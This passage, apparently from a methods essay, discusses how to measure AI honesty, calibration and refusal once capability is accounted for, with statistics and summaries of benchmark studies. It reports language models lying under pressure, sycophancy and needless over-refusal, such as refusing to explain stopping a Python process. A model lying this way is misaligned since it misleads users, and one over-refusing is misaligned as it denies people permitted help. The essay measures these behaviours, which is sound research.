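|---|---|---|
| Noise in the baseline | Residuals correlate with capability benchmarks outside the baseline | Use more benchmarks or a structural equation model |
| Wrong curve | Residuals bend when plotted against capability | Fit an S-shaped curve, with a lower limit for guessing |
| Wrong content | Residuals correlate with a skill the baseline lacks, such as tool use | Build the baseline from harmless tasks that need the same skills |
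| Missing second factor | A gap between developers shrinks on honesty tests without code | Add the speciality to the baseline, and report results with and without it |
| Over-adjustment | Refusals lower capability scores, or one training step changes both scores | Score refusals separately, and compare a model with its own earlier version |
| Disposition depends on capability | Raw rates differ widely while residuals are close to zero | Report the raw rate, and test the ability separately |
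| Different slopes or levels | Residuals rise or fall with capability within a family or generation | Fit separate slopes, and investigate differences in level |
| Training for the test | Residuals change with the question format | Prepare all models equally for the baseline tests, but not for the honesty test |

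## Measuring honesty once capability is accounted for

Several qualities are called honesty, and they depend on capability to different degrees. A model that says the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 is accurate on this point, meaning that its belief matches the facts. If a user then insists that the year was 1932 and the model agrees, it is being sycophantic, or telling people what they seem to want to hear. The new answer is untruthful because it is false, and dishonest because it contradicts what the model said without pressure. A model that believed the year was 1935 and said so would be untruthful but honest. Calibration concerns confidence. If a well-calibrated model gives each of many answers a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of them are right.

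### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues measured how closely safety benchmarks follow capability in 26 chat models, from Qwen-1.5 0.5B to Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. The models are now dated, but the method is still a good starting point. They took scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, and extracted the first principal component, which explained 70.8% of the variance. Each model's position on that component was its capabilities score. They left safety benchmarks out of this calculation so that none would correlate with the score simply by being part of it.

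They then calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, after turning every scale so that higher meant safer. For the 21 models whose training compute they knew or could estimate, they repeated this with compute. They write correlations as percentages, so 81.2% means 0.812:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
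|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

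To put these figures in context, Ren and colleagues note that their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. That is too low a standard, because a benchmark correlates more strongly with a combination of 12 others than with any one of them. If 12 benchmarks correlate at 0.675 with one another and with a thirteenth, the thirteenth correlates with their average at

12 × 0.675 / √(12 + 12 × 11 × 0.675) ≈ 0.81

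TruthfulQA's correlation of 81.2% is almost exactly what we would expect from another capability benchmark. Chatbot Arena's correlation of 62.1% looks about as typical as TruthfulQA's by the first standard, but it is well below the second.

More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong, but worse on the sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI tests, which measure how a model behaves. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference between moral knowledge and moral behaviour may be general, but warn against relying on it without checking the correlations of each new benchmark.

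"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" considers WMDP safe from safetywashing because more capable models get lower scores, which nobody could present as progress in safety. But when computing residuals, a negative correlation with capability requires as much adjustment as a positive one of the same strength. Capability accounts for about 77% of the variance in WMDP ranks, more than in any other row of the paper's table, and about 45% of the variance in sycophancy ranks, where the correlation is also negative.

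### Why the Brier score follows accuracy

The Brier score, a measure of calibration, is the clearest example of a safety score that also measures capability. On MMLU, it correlated 95.5% with accuracy across the chat models, while RMS calibration error, calculated from the same answers and confidences, correlated only 20.1%.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If c is the confidence and a is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, the score splits into two terms:

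Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

The first term is the calibration error, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second is the refinement term, which is small when nearly all answers at a given confidence are right, or nearly all wrong. Three imaginary models, each with the same confidence in every answer, show how the terms combine:

| Model | Answers right | Confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
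|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, calibrated | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Strong, calibrated | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Strong, overconfident | 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The overconfident model gets a much better Brier score than the weak model, even though the weak model is perfectly calibrated. In a panel where accuracy varies widely, the refinement term accounts for most of the differences in Brier score. The Brier score is still useful for comparing ways of calibrating a single model, because its accuracy stays roughly the same.

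Calculating the calibration term of the Brier score directly is far better than removing the part of the score that accuracy predicts, and it needs no other models and no fitted curve. Because the Brier score and accuracy have a correlation of 0.955, removing accuracy would leave about 9% of the variance, and if the score had a reliability of 0.97, about a third of that remainder would be error. Chat models had calibration errors 11.5% larger on average than base models, a difference that could be easy to miss in the Brier score.

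Ren and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmarks in general control for capability by design. They doubt that researchers will keep adjusting scores for capability afterwards. In early work on image recognition, researchers proposed robustness scores that controlled for capability, but later studies gradually returned to scores that didn't.

However, a design that removes capability can remove other things too. The refinement term also falls when a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The weak model in the table has zero calibration error, even though it is 60% confident in every answer and so can't tell which ones are right. Calibration error alone therefore misses part of what we mean by knowing one's limits.

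### What a high correlation can show

According to Ren and colleagues, a high correlation indicates that a benchmark probably measures capability and not a separate safety attribute. This is a reasonable warning, but like the general factor's share of the variance, the correlation depends on how spread out the models are. If a new panel's spread in capability is a fraction k of the old one's, and nothing else changes, a correlation of r becomes

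kr / √(k²r² + 1 − r²)

TruthfulQA's correlation with capability is 0.812, but it would fall to about 0.33 in a panel of models with a quarter of the spread in capability. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 40% low, so leaving out the very weak and very strong models would be enough to move the benchmark from "high" to "low".

Even in the original panel, a correlation of 0.812 leaves about 34% of the variance unexplained. If TruthfulQA scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard deviation of the residuals would be almost 6 points. The benchmark has 817 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of only 1.7 points, and most of that residual would recur on new questions of the same kind. A 6-point difference between two equally capable models would matter a great deal for a product that answers millions of questions about health or money.

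But that residual may reflect practice with multiple-choice questions, or exposure to more articles that debunk myths, more than a preference for the truth. Subtracting capability could also over-adjust the scores. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found a truthfulness factor among safety benchmarks, but calling a factor "truthfulness" doesn't settle these questions.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability does not guarantee that a benchmark is good. Scores assigned by coin toss would also be uncorrelated with capability.

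### Comparing statements with beliefs

The other remedy is to build a test on which extra knowledge shouldn't help. The MASK benchmark, from a later paper by Ren and colleagues, does this by judging each model against its own beliefs. It has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each contains a factual claim, a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, and neutral questions about the same fact. There are six kinds of prompt, including ones that ask the model to continue a draft containing a falsehood, produce a convenient statistic or stand by something false it said earlier.

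The test first records what the model states under pressure. It then asks the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no claims, adds two related questions. If all the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Another language model reads each answer and extracts the position it takes on the claim. A program then compares the positions:

1. If the statement contradicts the belief, the model has lied.
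2. If the two agree, the model has been honest, even if both are false.
3. If the model avoids taking a position or has no consistent belief, it has neither lied nor been honest.

The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), the share of examples without a lie. Comparing the model's belief with the facts gives a separate accuracy score. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result on 86.4% of them. They also asked GPT-4o, outside the original role, whether its earlier answers had been true. Its replies matched the automated results in 83.6% of cases.

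Lying was common, with rates among well-known models ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty.

However, MASK does not fully control for knowledge. A model can't lie about something it has no belief about, so ignorance raises its honesty score. These cases also count as inaccurate, so the scoring itself produces part of the negative correlation between honesty and accuracy. For example, Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, has the highest honesty score of the 32 models in the published results (86.9%) but the lowest share of explicitly honest answers (13.9%).

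We can use these results to compute real honesty residuals. A straight line fitted to the 32 models gives

predicted honesty score = 91.4 − 0.472 × accuracy

and these residuals, which have a standard deviation of 8.6 points across the panel:

| Model | Accuracy | Explicitly honest | Honesty score | Predicted | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 73.4% | 52.6% | +21 |
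| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 21.6% | 72.0% | 57.3% | +15 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 86.9% | 80.5% | +6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 55.5% | 54.3% | +1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.6% | 20.8% | 46.5% | 57.6% | −11 |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 37.0% | 57.2% | −20 |

The adjustment helps, since it moves Llama 3.2 1B below Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Llama 3.1 405B still has a large residual, even though it is explicitly honest no more often than GPT-4o. Its residual is large because it evaded the question or had no belief in half of the examples. We can't use a capability baseline to decide whether evasion should count in a model's favour, because that depends on what honesty means.

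The choice even affects the sign of the correlation. In a forum discussion with Ren and colleagues, a commenter calculated that accuracy correlated −0.72 with the published honesty score but −0.57 with honest answers as a share of honest answers and lies. In the published results, accuracy correlates about +0.21 with the share of explicitly honest answers, or +0.08 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ren and colleagues replied that a model that always evades has told no explicit lies, although some evasions may mislead by omission. When they dropped examples without a belief, the negative correlation between honesty and compute weakened. It disappeared when they also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts. They are confident that honesty didn't improve with scale, but not that it got worse.

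Changing a model's behaviour without giving it new knowledge provides better evidence that the score reflects a disposition. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty scores of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B by 12.2 and 8.8 points, respectively. Adjusting the models' internal representations towards those they have when prompted to be honest raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points.

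### Newer models on MASK

Later results reverse the correlation between honesty and capability. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which is based on the 500 unpublished examples, has top scores of about 96%. The LessWrong forum post *smarter models lie less* compares the leaderboard's scores with three capability benchmarks. The correlations were 0.52 with ARC-AGI-1, 0.47 with LiveBench and 0.15 with Humanity's Last Exam, each calculated from 24 to 28 models. The interval for Humanity's Last Exam includes zero. Removing the entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lied unusually often for its capability, raised all three correlations.

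The reversal is most likely due to the change of panel. The 2025 paper included many small open models that often had no belief to contradict, while the later comparison covered models strong enough to appear on demanding leaderboards. Developers had also had time to train models not to lie in this way. A baseline fitted to the first panel would predict that today's most capable models lie the most, and would give many of them large positive residuals.

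*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of a replication, reports that most of seven newer models fell on or below the old trend line between compute and honesty. Two were much more honest than the line predicted, and were also at or near the top for accuracy. The preview omits the figures, and its compute values are estimates for models whose developers don't disclose them. Still, distances from a trend line are residuals, and we would expect such a split between otherwise similar models if some developers had trained for honesty and others hadn't. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise summarises MASK-based tests in which honesty differed between model families even at similar size and accuracy.

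Comparing the same model at different reasoning settings removes many of the differences between developers. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.3% without extended thinking and 82.1% with it. OpenAI's o3-mini scores 49.7%, 48.9% and 46.8% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More reasoning made Claude lie less but made little difference to o3-mini, so a single slope for capability would be wrong for at least one of them.

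A high score can also fall in a later model. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of a system card from Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4%, compared with 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, then reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew were false when it judged the harm to be low. It was stronger than its predecessors at coding and professional work. It was also less likely than they were to claim falsely that it had finished a task, so an average of the two kinds of honesty might have shown no change.

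Results were less encouraging under another form of pressure. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) compared models' estimates from a hospital dataset under neutral prompts and under prompts that pushed for a different answer. The models with the most accurate neutral estimates, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, tended to change their estimates most when pushed. This resembles the earlier result on sycophancy, but it comes from one dataset.

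### Admitting ignorance

MASK leaves out most cases in which a model doesn't know the answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, published in September 2026, concentrates on them. Its 3,000 questions fall into four equal groups. They ask about invented people and places, events after the model's training data ends, very obscure facts, and documents with the relevant value blacked out. For each model, the researchers calculated three scores:

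- restraint, the share of answers that decline or hedge;
- avoidance of false assertions, one minus the share of answers that are false and unqualified;
- calibration, one minus the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, counting only unqualified answers.

The overall score weights them at 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. None of the 14 models used extended reasoning. GPT-4o mini scored lowest at 0.31 and Claude 5 Sonnet highest at 0.81.

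To check whether capability explained this range, the researchers used the easy reading test described in the introduction, which restored the missing values in 259 of the documents. No model made more than five errors. Equally accurate models would be expected to make about two errors each, give or take one or two by chance, and the differences between models were not statistically detectable (p = 0.30). Any correlation between these results and honesty would have reflected noise, so the researchers withheld it, as planned.

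The restored documents are still useful as a control. Models declined or hedged 96.6% of the time when a value was missing and nearly always reported it when it was present, so they were not simply refusing everything. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, both answered all 259 questions correctly, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.41 on overall honesty and Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.78. General capability is unlikely to explain that gap, since Claude 3 Haiku is far weaker on most tests. The researchers considered using published MMLU-Pro or GPQA scores as a harder baseline for the whole panel, but many were missing and others came from models using tools or extended reasoning.

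The honesty score also partly reflects knowledge, because a model that knows an obscure fact and states it plainly avoids a false assertion. This group of questions supplied 83% of all the correct, unqualified answers. The effect is small, with such answers adding about 0.05 to Claude 5 Sonnet's score of 0.81.

The automated marking is a bigger concern. Two people independently labelled 560 answers, and the program understated restraint by an average of 14 percentage points compared with their agreed labels. The understatement was about 12 points smaller for Claude models than for the others, which favoured the four top-ranked models. Those four also came first under the human labels, so the marking doesn't explain their lead, but it would add a false difference between developers to any residual.

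The models also did not show one uniform tendency to admit ignorance. Scores on invented entities correlated 0.95 with those on recent events but −0.14 with those on blacked-out documents. With 14 models, the interval for the second correlation runs from −0.55 to 0.31. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented entities and first on the documents. A residual from the overall score would combine these results and could make a model with one serious weakness look average.

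### The search for a validated honesty residual

None of these studies tests whether models with higher honesty residuals also behave more honestly in a different setting. Some outside evidence supports unadjusted scores. Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, and estimated how strongly each model's choices favored honesty. Models that favored it more lied less on MASK, with a correlation of −51.9% when examples without a consistent belief were included. Ren and colleagues did not adjust either measure for capability, so the result doesn't validate honesty residuals.

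The closest test of a residual concerns confidence within individual models. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and state their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran also recorded the probability that the model had assigned to its answer, which predicted whether the answer was right better than the stated confidence did.

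He then removed the part of stated confidence that was shared with this probability. The residual barely predicted whether answers were correct, but it still predicted whether the model would stand by them. It therefore predicts behaviour outside the data used to compute it, as an honesty residual would have to. However, it compares different questions put to the same model, not different models, and being ready to stand by an answer isn't the same as being honest.

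Kumaran's result also complicates the use of stated confidence to measure calibration. In the *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* experiment, models were told to report a confidence of 0 whenever they gave no answer. Compliance ranged from 7% to 80%, and some models reported numbers like 0.95, apparently meaning that they were sure about declining. A residual from a calibration score may therefore reflect how a model uses the confidence scale or how readily it commits to an answer, as well as how well it knows its limits.

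## Measuring refusal once capability is accounted for

A refusal rate is hard to interpret because a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests may be good at telling them from harmless ones, or it may refuse anything that sounds dangerous. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives an example of needless refusal. Asked how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, Llama-2 declined to explain how to "harm or kill any living being, including a Python process".

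*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines over-refusal as refusing to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible. One of its examples is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

A single refusal score can't show whether a model over-refuses. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) compares models on 166 prompts from categories that leading models typically refuse. Higher scores mostly mean fewer refusals, and the scores range from 4.8 for gpt-oss-20b to 57.1 for Hermes 4. Without a matching set of harmless prompts, we can't tell whether gpt-oss-20b is good at identifying harmful requests or just cautious.

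### Strictness and discrimination

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates these two explanations. Suppose a model gives every request an internal harmfulness score and refuses any request above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve, and those of harmful requests follow another one of the same width, further up the scale. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F is the share of harmless ones, then

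d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. The first quantity, d′, is the distance between the two curves and measures discrimination. The second, c, is the criterion, which is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A lower criterion means a stricter model, one that refuses more readily.

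| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Discrimination d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| B | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | +0.22 |

Model A looks safer on a test of harmful requests alone, but only because it refuses more readily. Model B is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If B's developer lowered its criterion for refusing to match A's, B would refuse 94% of harmful requests and 29% of harmless ones, outperforming A on both.

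Discrimination (d′) is closer to a capability, because a model has to understand a request to judge whether it is harmful, while the criterion is closer to a disposition. Calculating them separately therefore removes some of the effect of capability without using another benchmark. However, a model can recognise a harmful request and help anyway, which lowers d′ even though the model understood the request.

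The criterion isn't free of capability either. The threshold that minimises the total cost of mistakes is

c = ln(β) / d′

where β is the number of harmless requests per harmful one, multiplied by the cost of a needless refusal and divided by the cost of a harmful answer. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a harmful answer is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, β is about 10. The best criterion is then 1.15 for a model with a d′ of 2, but 0.58 for one with a d′ of 4. Two developers with the same priorities would choose different criteria, and the more discriminating model would look stricter.

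We should therefore compare both quantities with what general capability predicts. We can get the same information from the residuals of the two refusal rates, after converting the rates with z. A model with positive residuals for both harmful and harmless requests is stricter than its capability predicts. If the residual is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones, the model distinguishes the two kinds of request better than predicted.

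The criterion also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under 72 different system prompts. The average criterion was 0.30 under prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 under prompts that emphasised answering, and every model shifted in the same direction. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, lowering the criterion from 0.55 to 0.30 raises refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. More detailed instructions also made models stricter, but average d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Comparing models' strictness fairly therefore requires giving them all the same system prompt.

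Discrimination (d′) varied far more between models, from 0.98 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking at the top is unreliable because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests. A model that refused seven of eight harmful requests and one of 20 harmless ones would have a d′ of 2.8 with a standard error of about 0.7. Gupta and Tanwisuth also counted a safe alternative or a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, so a model that politely steers people away from harm can get a low d′.

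### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

If strictness is a real dimension, it should appear when we analyse many refusal tests together. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* is the broadest such analysis, covering 192 models and eight benchmarks. AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and AHB contain harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard, the difficult part of Cui and colleagues' benchmark, contains harmless requests that sound harmful. Health-ORSC tests judgments about health requests whose harm depends on context. The eighth benchmark is TruthfulQA.

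The researchers used the two-parameter model, which is the standard formula of item response theory from the introduction:

P(x_mj = 1) = σ(a_j(θ_m − b_j))

Here x is 1 if model m, whose level is θ, gives the response that the benchmark rewards on question j, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its sharpness. If b is 0 and a is 2, a model with a level of −1 has a 12% chance of passing and a model with a level of 1 has an 88% chance. If b is 0 and a is 0.5, their chances are 38% and 62%, so the result is much weaker evidence of either model's level.

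The fitted values of *a* varied about tenfold within every benchmark, so the researchers rejected a simpler model with one value for all questions. But 192 models are few for estimating thousands of parameters. When they split the panel in half, the 25 sharpest AdvBench questions in one half kept only 28% of their apparent sharpness in the other. Adding assumptions that pulled extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

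They fitted each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight levels, and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. They let the factors correlate.

| Factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | Poor (RMSEA 0.32) |
| 2 | 69% | Below the usual standard (CFI 0.88) |
| 3 | 77% | Acceptable by CFI (0.97) |

The first factor in the three-factor solution is refusal strictness, with HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate 0.89, but each correlates between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, where a high score means answering harmless requests. Averaging the raw scores would therefore cancel out much of what they have in common. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard raises the average correlation among these three benchmarks from −0.18 to 0.78.

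TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer form a truthfulness factor, which has a correlation of 0.01 with strictness. AdvBench and Health-ORSC form a contextual harm factor, which has a correlation of 0.65 with strictness.

The strictness factor has the best support. The number of factors is less certain, because one version of parallel analysis supported three and another supported two. An analysis of individual questions also supported two by one criterion. The researchers consider it firmly established only that there are at least two factors.

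The third factor might also come from the scoring. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by searching for fixed phrases. The others use language models, trained classifiers or a measure of similarity to reference answers. A model that declines in unusual words could lose credit on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC, so their scores would correlate even if their questions had little in common. Scoring all eight benchmarks with the same method would test this.

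The name of the truthfulness factor is questionable too, since Do-Not-Answer tests responses to harmful requests. The link may be that correcting a false premise is a good response to some of its questions and would also help on TruthfulQA. Truthfulness is also related to at least one refusal test, since TruthfulQA correlates −0.56 with AHB.

Most importantly for our purposes, the researchers did not remove any measure of capability. Their factors describe the structure of safety scores, not of residuals, and removing capability could change that structure a great deal. Suppose truthfulness correlates 0.8 with capability, roughly as TruthfulQA did in *Safetywashing*, and strictness correlates −0.3 with it. The partial correlation between truthfulness and strictness is then

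(0.01 + 0.8 × 0.3) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.3²)) ≈ 0.44

If strictness instead correlates +0.3 with capability, the result is −0.40. Two dispositions that look independent in the raw scores could be clearly related among equally capable models. Many of the 134 models already have general capability scores, so this analysis could be run on them without collecting new refusals.

Adding strictness to an existing score matrix would also take few questions. A fixed set of 25 ranked new models on strictness almost the same way the full tests did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Random sets of the same size reached 0.90, so careful selection made little difference here.

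### Do stricter models always over-refuse?

Studies disagree about whether models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. Cui and colleagues found a very strong relation in 2024, and so did *SSP-Bench* (2026). Al Hasan and Biswas found almost none among open models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested models on instructions for a care robot, found almost none overall but a strong one within two model families. In this table, a positive correlation means that models that refuse or avoid more harmful requests also over-refuse more:

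| Study | Panel | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 32 models | 0.89 |
| *SSP-Bench* | Models from several developers | 0.84 |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 models | 0.67 to 0.77 |
| *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* | 72 models | 0.10 |
| The same study | 7 Claude models | 0.89 |
| The same study | 7 Gemini models | 0.82 |
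| Al Hasan and Biswas | 21 open models | 0.03 |

Signal detection theory explains how all these results could be right. Rearranging its two equations gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. A stricter criterion raises both refusal rates, while better discrimination raises one and lowers the other. If d′ and c are unrelated across the panel, the correlation between the two converted rates is

(Var(c) − Var(d′)/4) / (Var(c) + Var(d′)/4)

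If the criterion has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is 0.6 when the standard deviation of d′ is also 0.5, zero when it is 1, and −0.6 when it is 2. The trade-off will therefore look strong among models that discriminate about equally well, but mixing good and bad discriminators can hide it. This would explain the strong correlations within the Claude and Gemini families if each developer's models differ mainly in strictness. Seven models is a small sample, though, and the interval for the Claude family runs from about 0.4 to 0.98.

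The near-zero correlation for open models depends heavily on Airavata, a small Indian model that distinguishes poorly between harmful and harmless prompts. It refused 41% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 12% of the harmful ones. In the published OR-Bench rates, the correlation is 0.02 with Airavata and about 0.38 without it. Noise probably also weakens the relation. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models to grade the answers. Across the tested models, the over-refusal rates from the two graders correlated at 0.99, but the harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.36.

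The strong correlations may be too high. Cui and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones, and three other models voted on whether each result was safe. They estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass such a vote are still harmful, or about 1,400 of the 80,000 prompts in the full benchmark. They chose the roughly 1,000 prompts in the hard subset because at least three of the largest or newest models had refused them. Models refuse harmful prompts far more often than harmless ones, so this selection could have concentrated the mislabelled prompts in the hard subset. Every correct refusal of a mislabelled prompt counts as over-refusal, which exaggerates the trade-off. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* takes its over-refusal scores from the same subset.

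### Size, capability and developer

Most recent studies find that over-refusal depends much more on who trained a model than on its size. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 29 models on 1,100 harmless prompts that sound harmful. Llama-3.2-1B answered 78% of them, and Llama-3.1-405B answered 56%. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the most capable models tested, answered fewer than half, while DeepSeek-R1 answered 88%.

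*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) likewise found that size made no difference to refusals of politically sensitive content. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was the most likely to refuse outright, and OLMo 7B, almost the same size, was the most likely to comply. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which asked 16 models to answer as people from various social groups, the choice of model mattered more than scale. Qwen1.5-32B needlessly refused 17% of requests to judge offensiveness, but the Qwen2.5 models refused almost none. *aiXamine* (2025) argues that larger models over-refuse less, since Qwen2.5-14B did so less than Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama-3.2-3B less than Llama-3.2-1B, but two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general trend.

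But these results don't show that capability has no effect on refusal. If larger models have a d′ that is higher by 1 and their developers lower the criterion by 0.5, the over-refusal rate on harmless requests stays the same, while refusals of harmful requests rise by one standard deviation. A test of only harmless prompts would miss both changes. A tiny model would also get credit on such a test for answering a prompt only because it failed to detect that the prompt sounded dangerous.

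Stronger evidence that refusal can change separately from capability comes from a training experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They trained copies of the base version of Llama-3-8B on general reasoning examples, with or without about 1,300 examples of careful answers to prompts that sound harmful:

| Training data | MMLU | Safe responses to harmful prompts (AdvBench) | Helpful responses to harmless prompts (OR-Bench) |
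|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 66.6% | 17.1% | 98.3% |
| Reasoning and careful answers | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |

The safety score rose by 83 points while the academic knowledge score stayed the same. No baseline of general capability could have predicted that change, so nearly all of it would appear in the residual.

It is less clear that the training made the model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The scoring counts a careful partial answer as a success on both, so a model that responded to every prompt with some safe information and a warning would score 100% on both without distinguishing them. The added examples teach answers of roughly this form.

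Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability and still found large differences between developers in compliance with harmful requests (ε² = 0.57, where 1 would mean the developer explained all the variation in ranks). Across 41 models, safety on this test correlated only 0.34 with academic knowledge. Subtracting a baseline with that correlation removes about 12% of the variance and leaves a residual that correlates 0.94 with the original score. Adjusting for general capability may therefore change the ranking of models on refusal very little. Failing to separate how strict a model is from how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones is likely to be the bigger mistake.

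The developer's name is not a reliable guide to strictness either. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal is stable within model families, but the differences they tested between the Llama and Qwen families weren't statistically significant, and their own OR-Bench results show large changes among Llama models. We can calculate approximate values of d′ and c from those results by counting every response to a harmful prompt as a refusal unless it was harmful:

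| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered harmfully | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% | 4.0 | −0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 0.5% | 4.4 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3% | 4.4% | 4.5 | +0.54 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 5.4 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% | 3.3 | +1.13 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% | 1.4 | −0.48 |

Discrimination changed little between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, although the later model is almost nine times larger. The main change was a 1.3 rise in the criterion. The later model gave more harmful answers and refused fewer harmless prompts, so Llama models would seem to have become worse or better at recognising danger depending on which rate was considered alone. The five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters differ widely in discrimination, from 1.4 for Airavata to 5.4 for Qwen. The highest values are imprecise,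 because Qwen's rate of harmful answers corresponds to about one prompt.

Tests of whether AI agents hold back when they should can also measure their skill at the task. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. An agent should carry out one version and hold back on the other, for example because the instructions contradict each other or a necessary tool fails. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 handled both versions correctly in 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs. But Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and held back on 65.4% of the others, while Claude completed 76.5% and held back on 79.0%. If we treat holding back as a refusal, their d′ values are similar, at 1.7 for Gemini and 1.5 for Claude, but Gemini's criterion is 0.46 and Claude's is −0.04, which means Claude was more inclined to refuse.

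Those criteria count every uncompleted task as one the agent chose not to do, though it may have tried and failed. Liu and colleagues therefore looked separately at the pairs in which the agent had completed the version it should carry out. On those pairs, Claude held back correctly 77.6% of the time and Gemini 65.7%, so Claude's greater restraint is not just a lack of skill. Most of the tasks involve missing information, conflicts and faulty tools, not malicious requests, so the result may not carry over to harmful tasks.

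## Testing whether a residual measures a disposition

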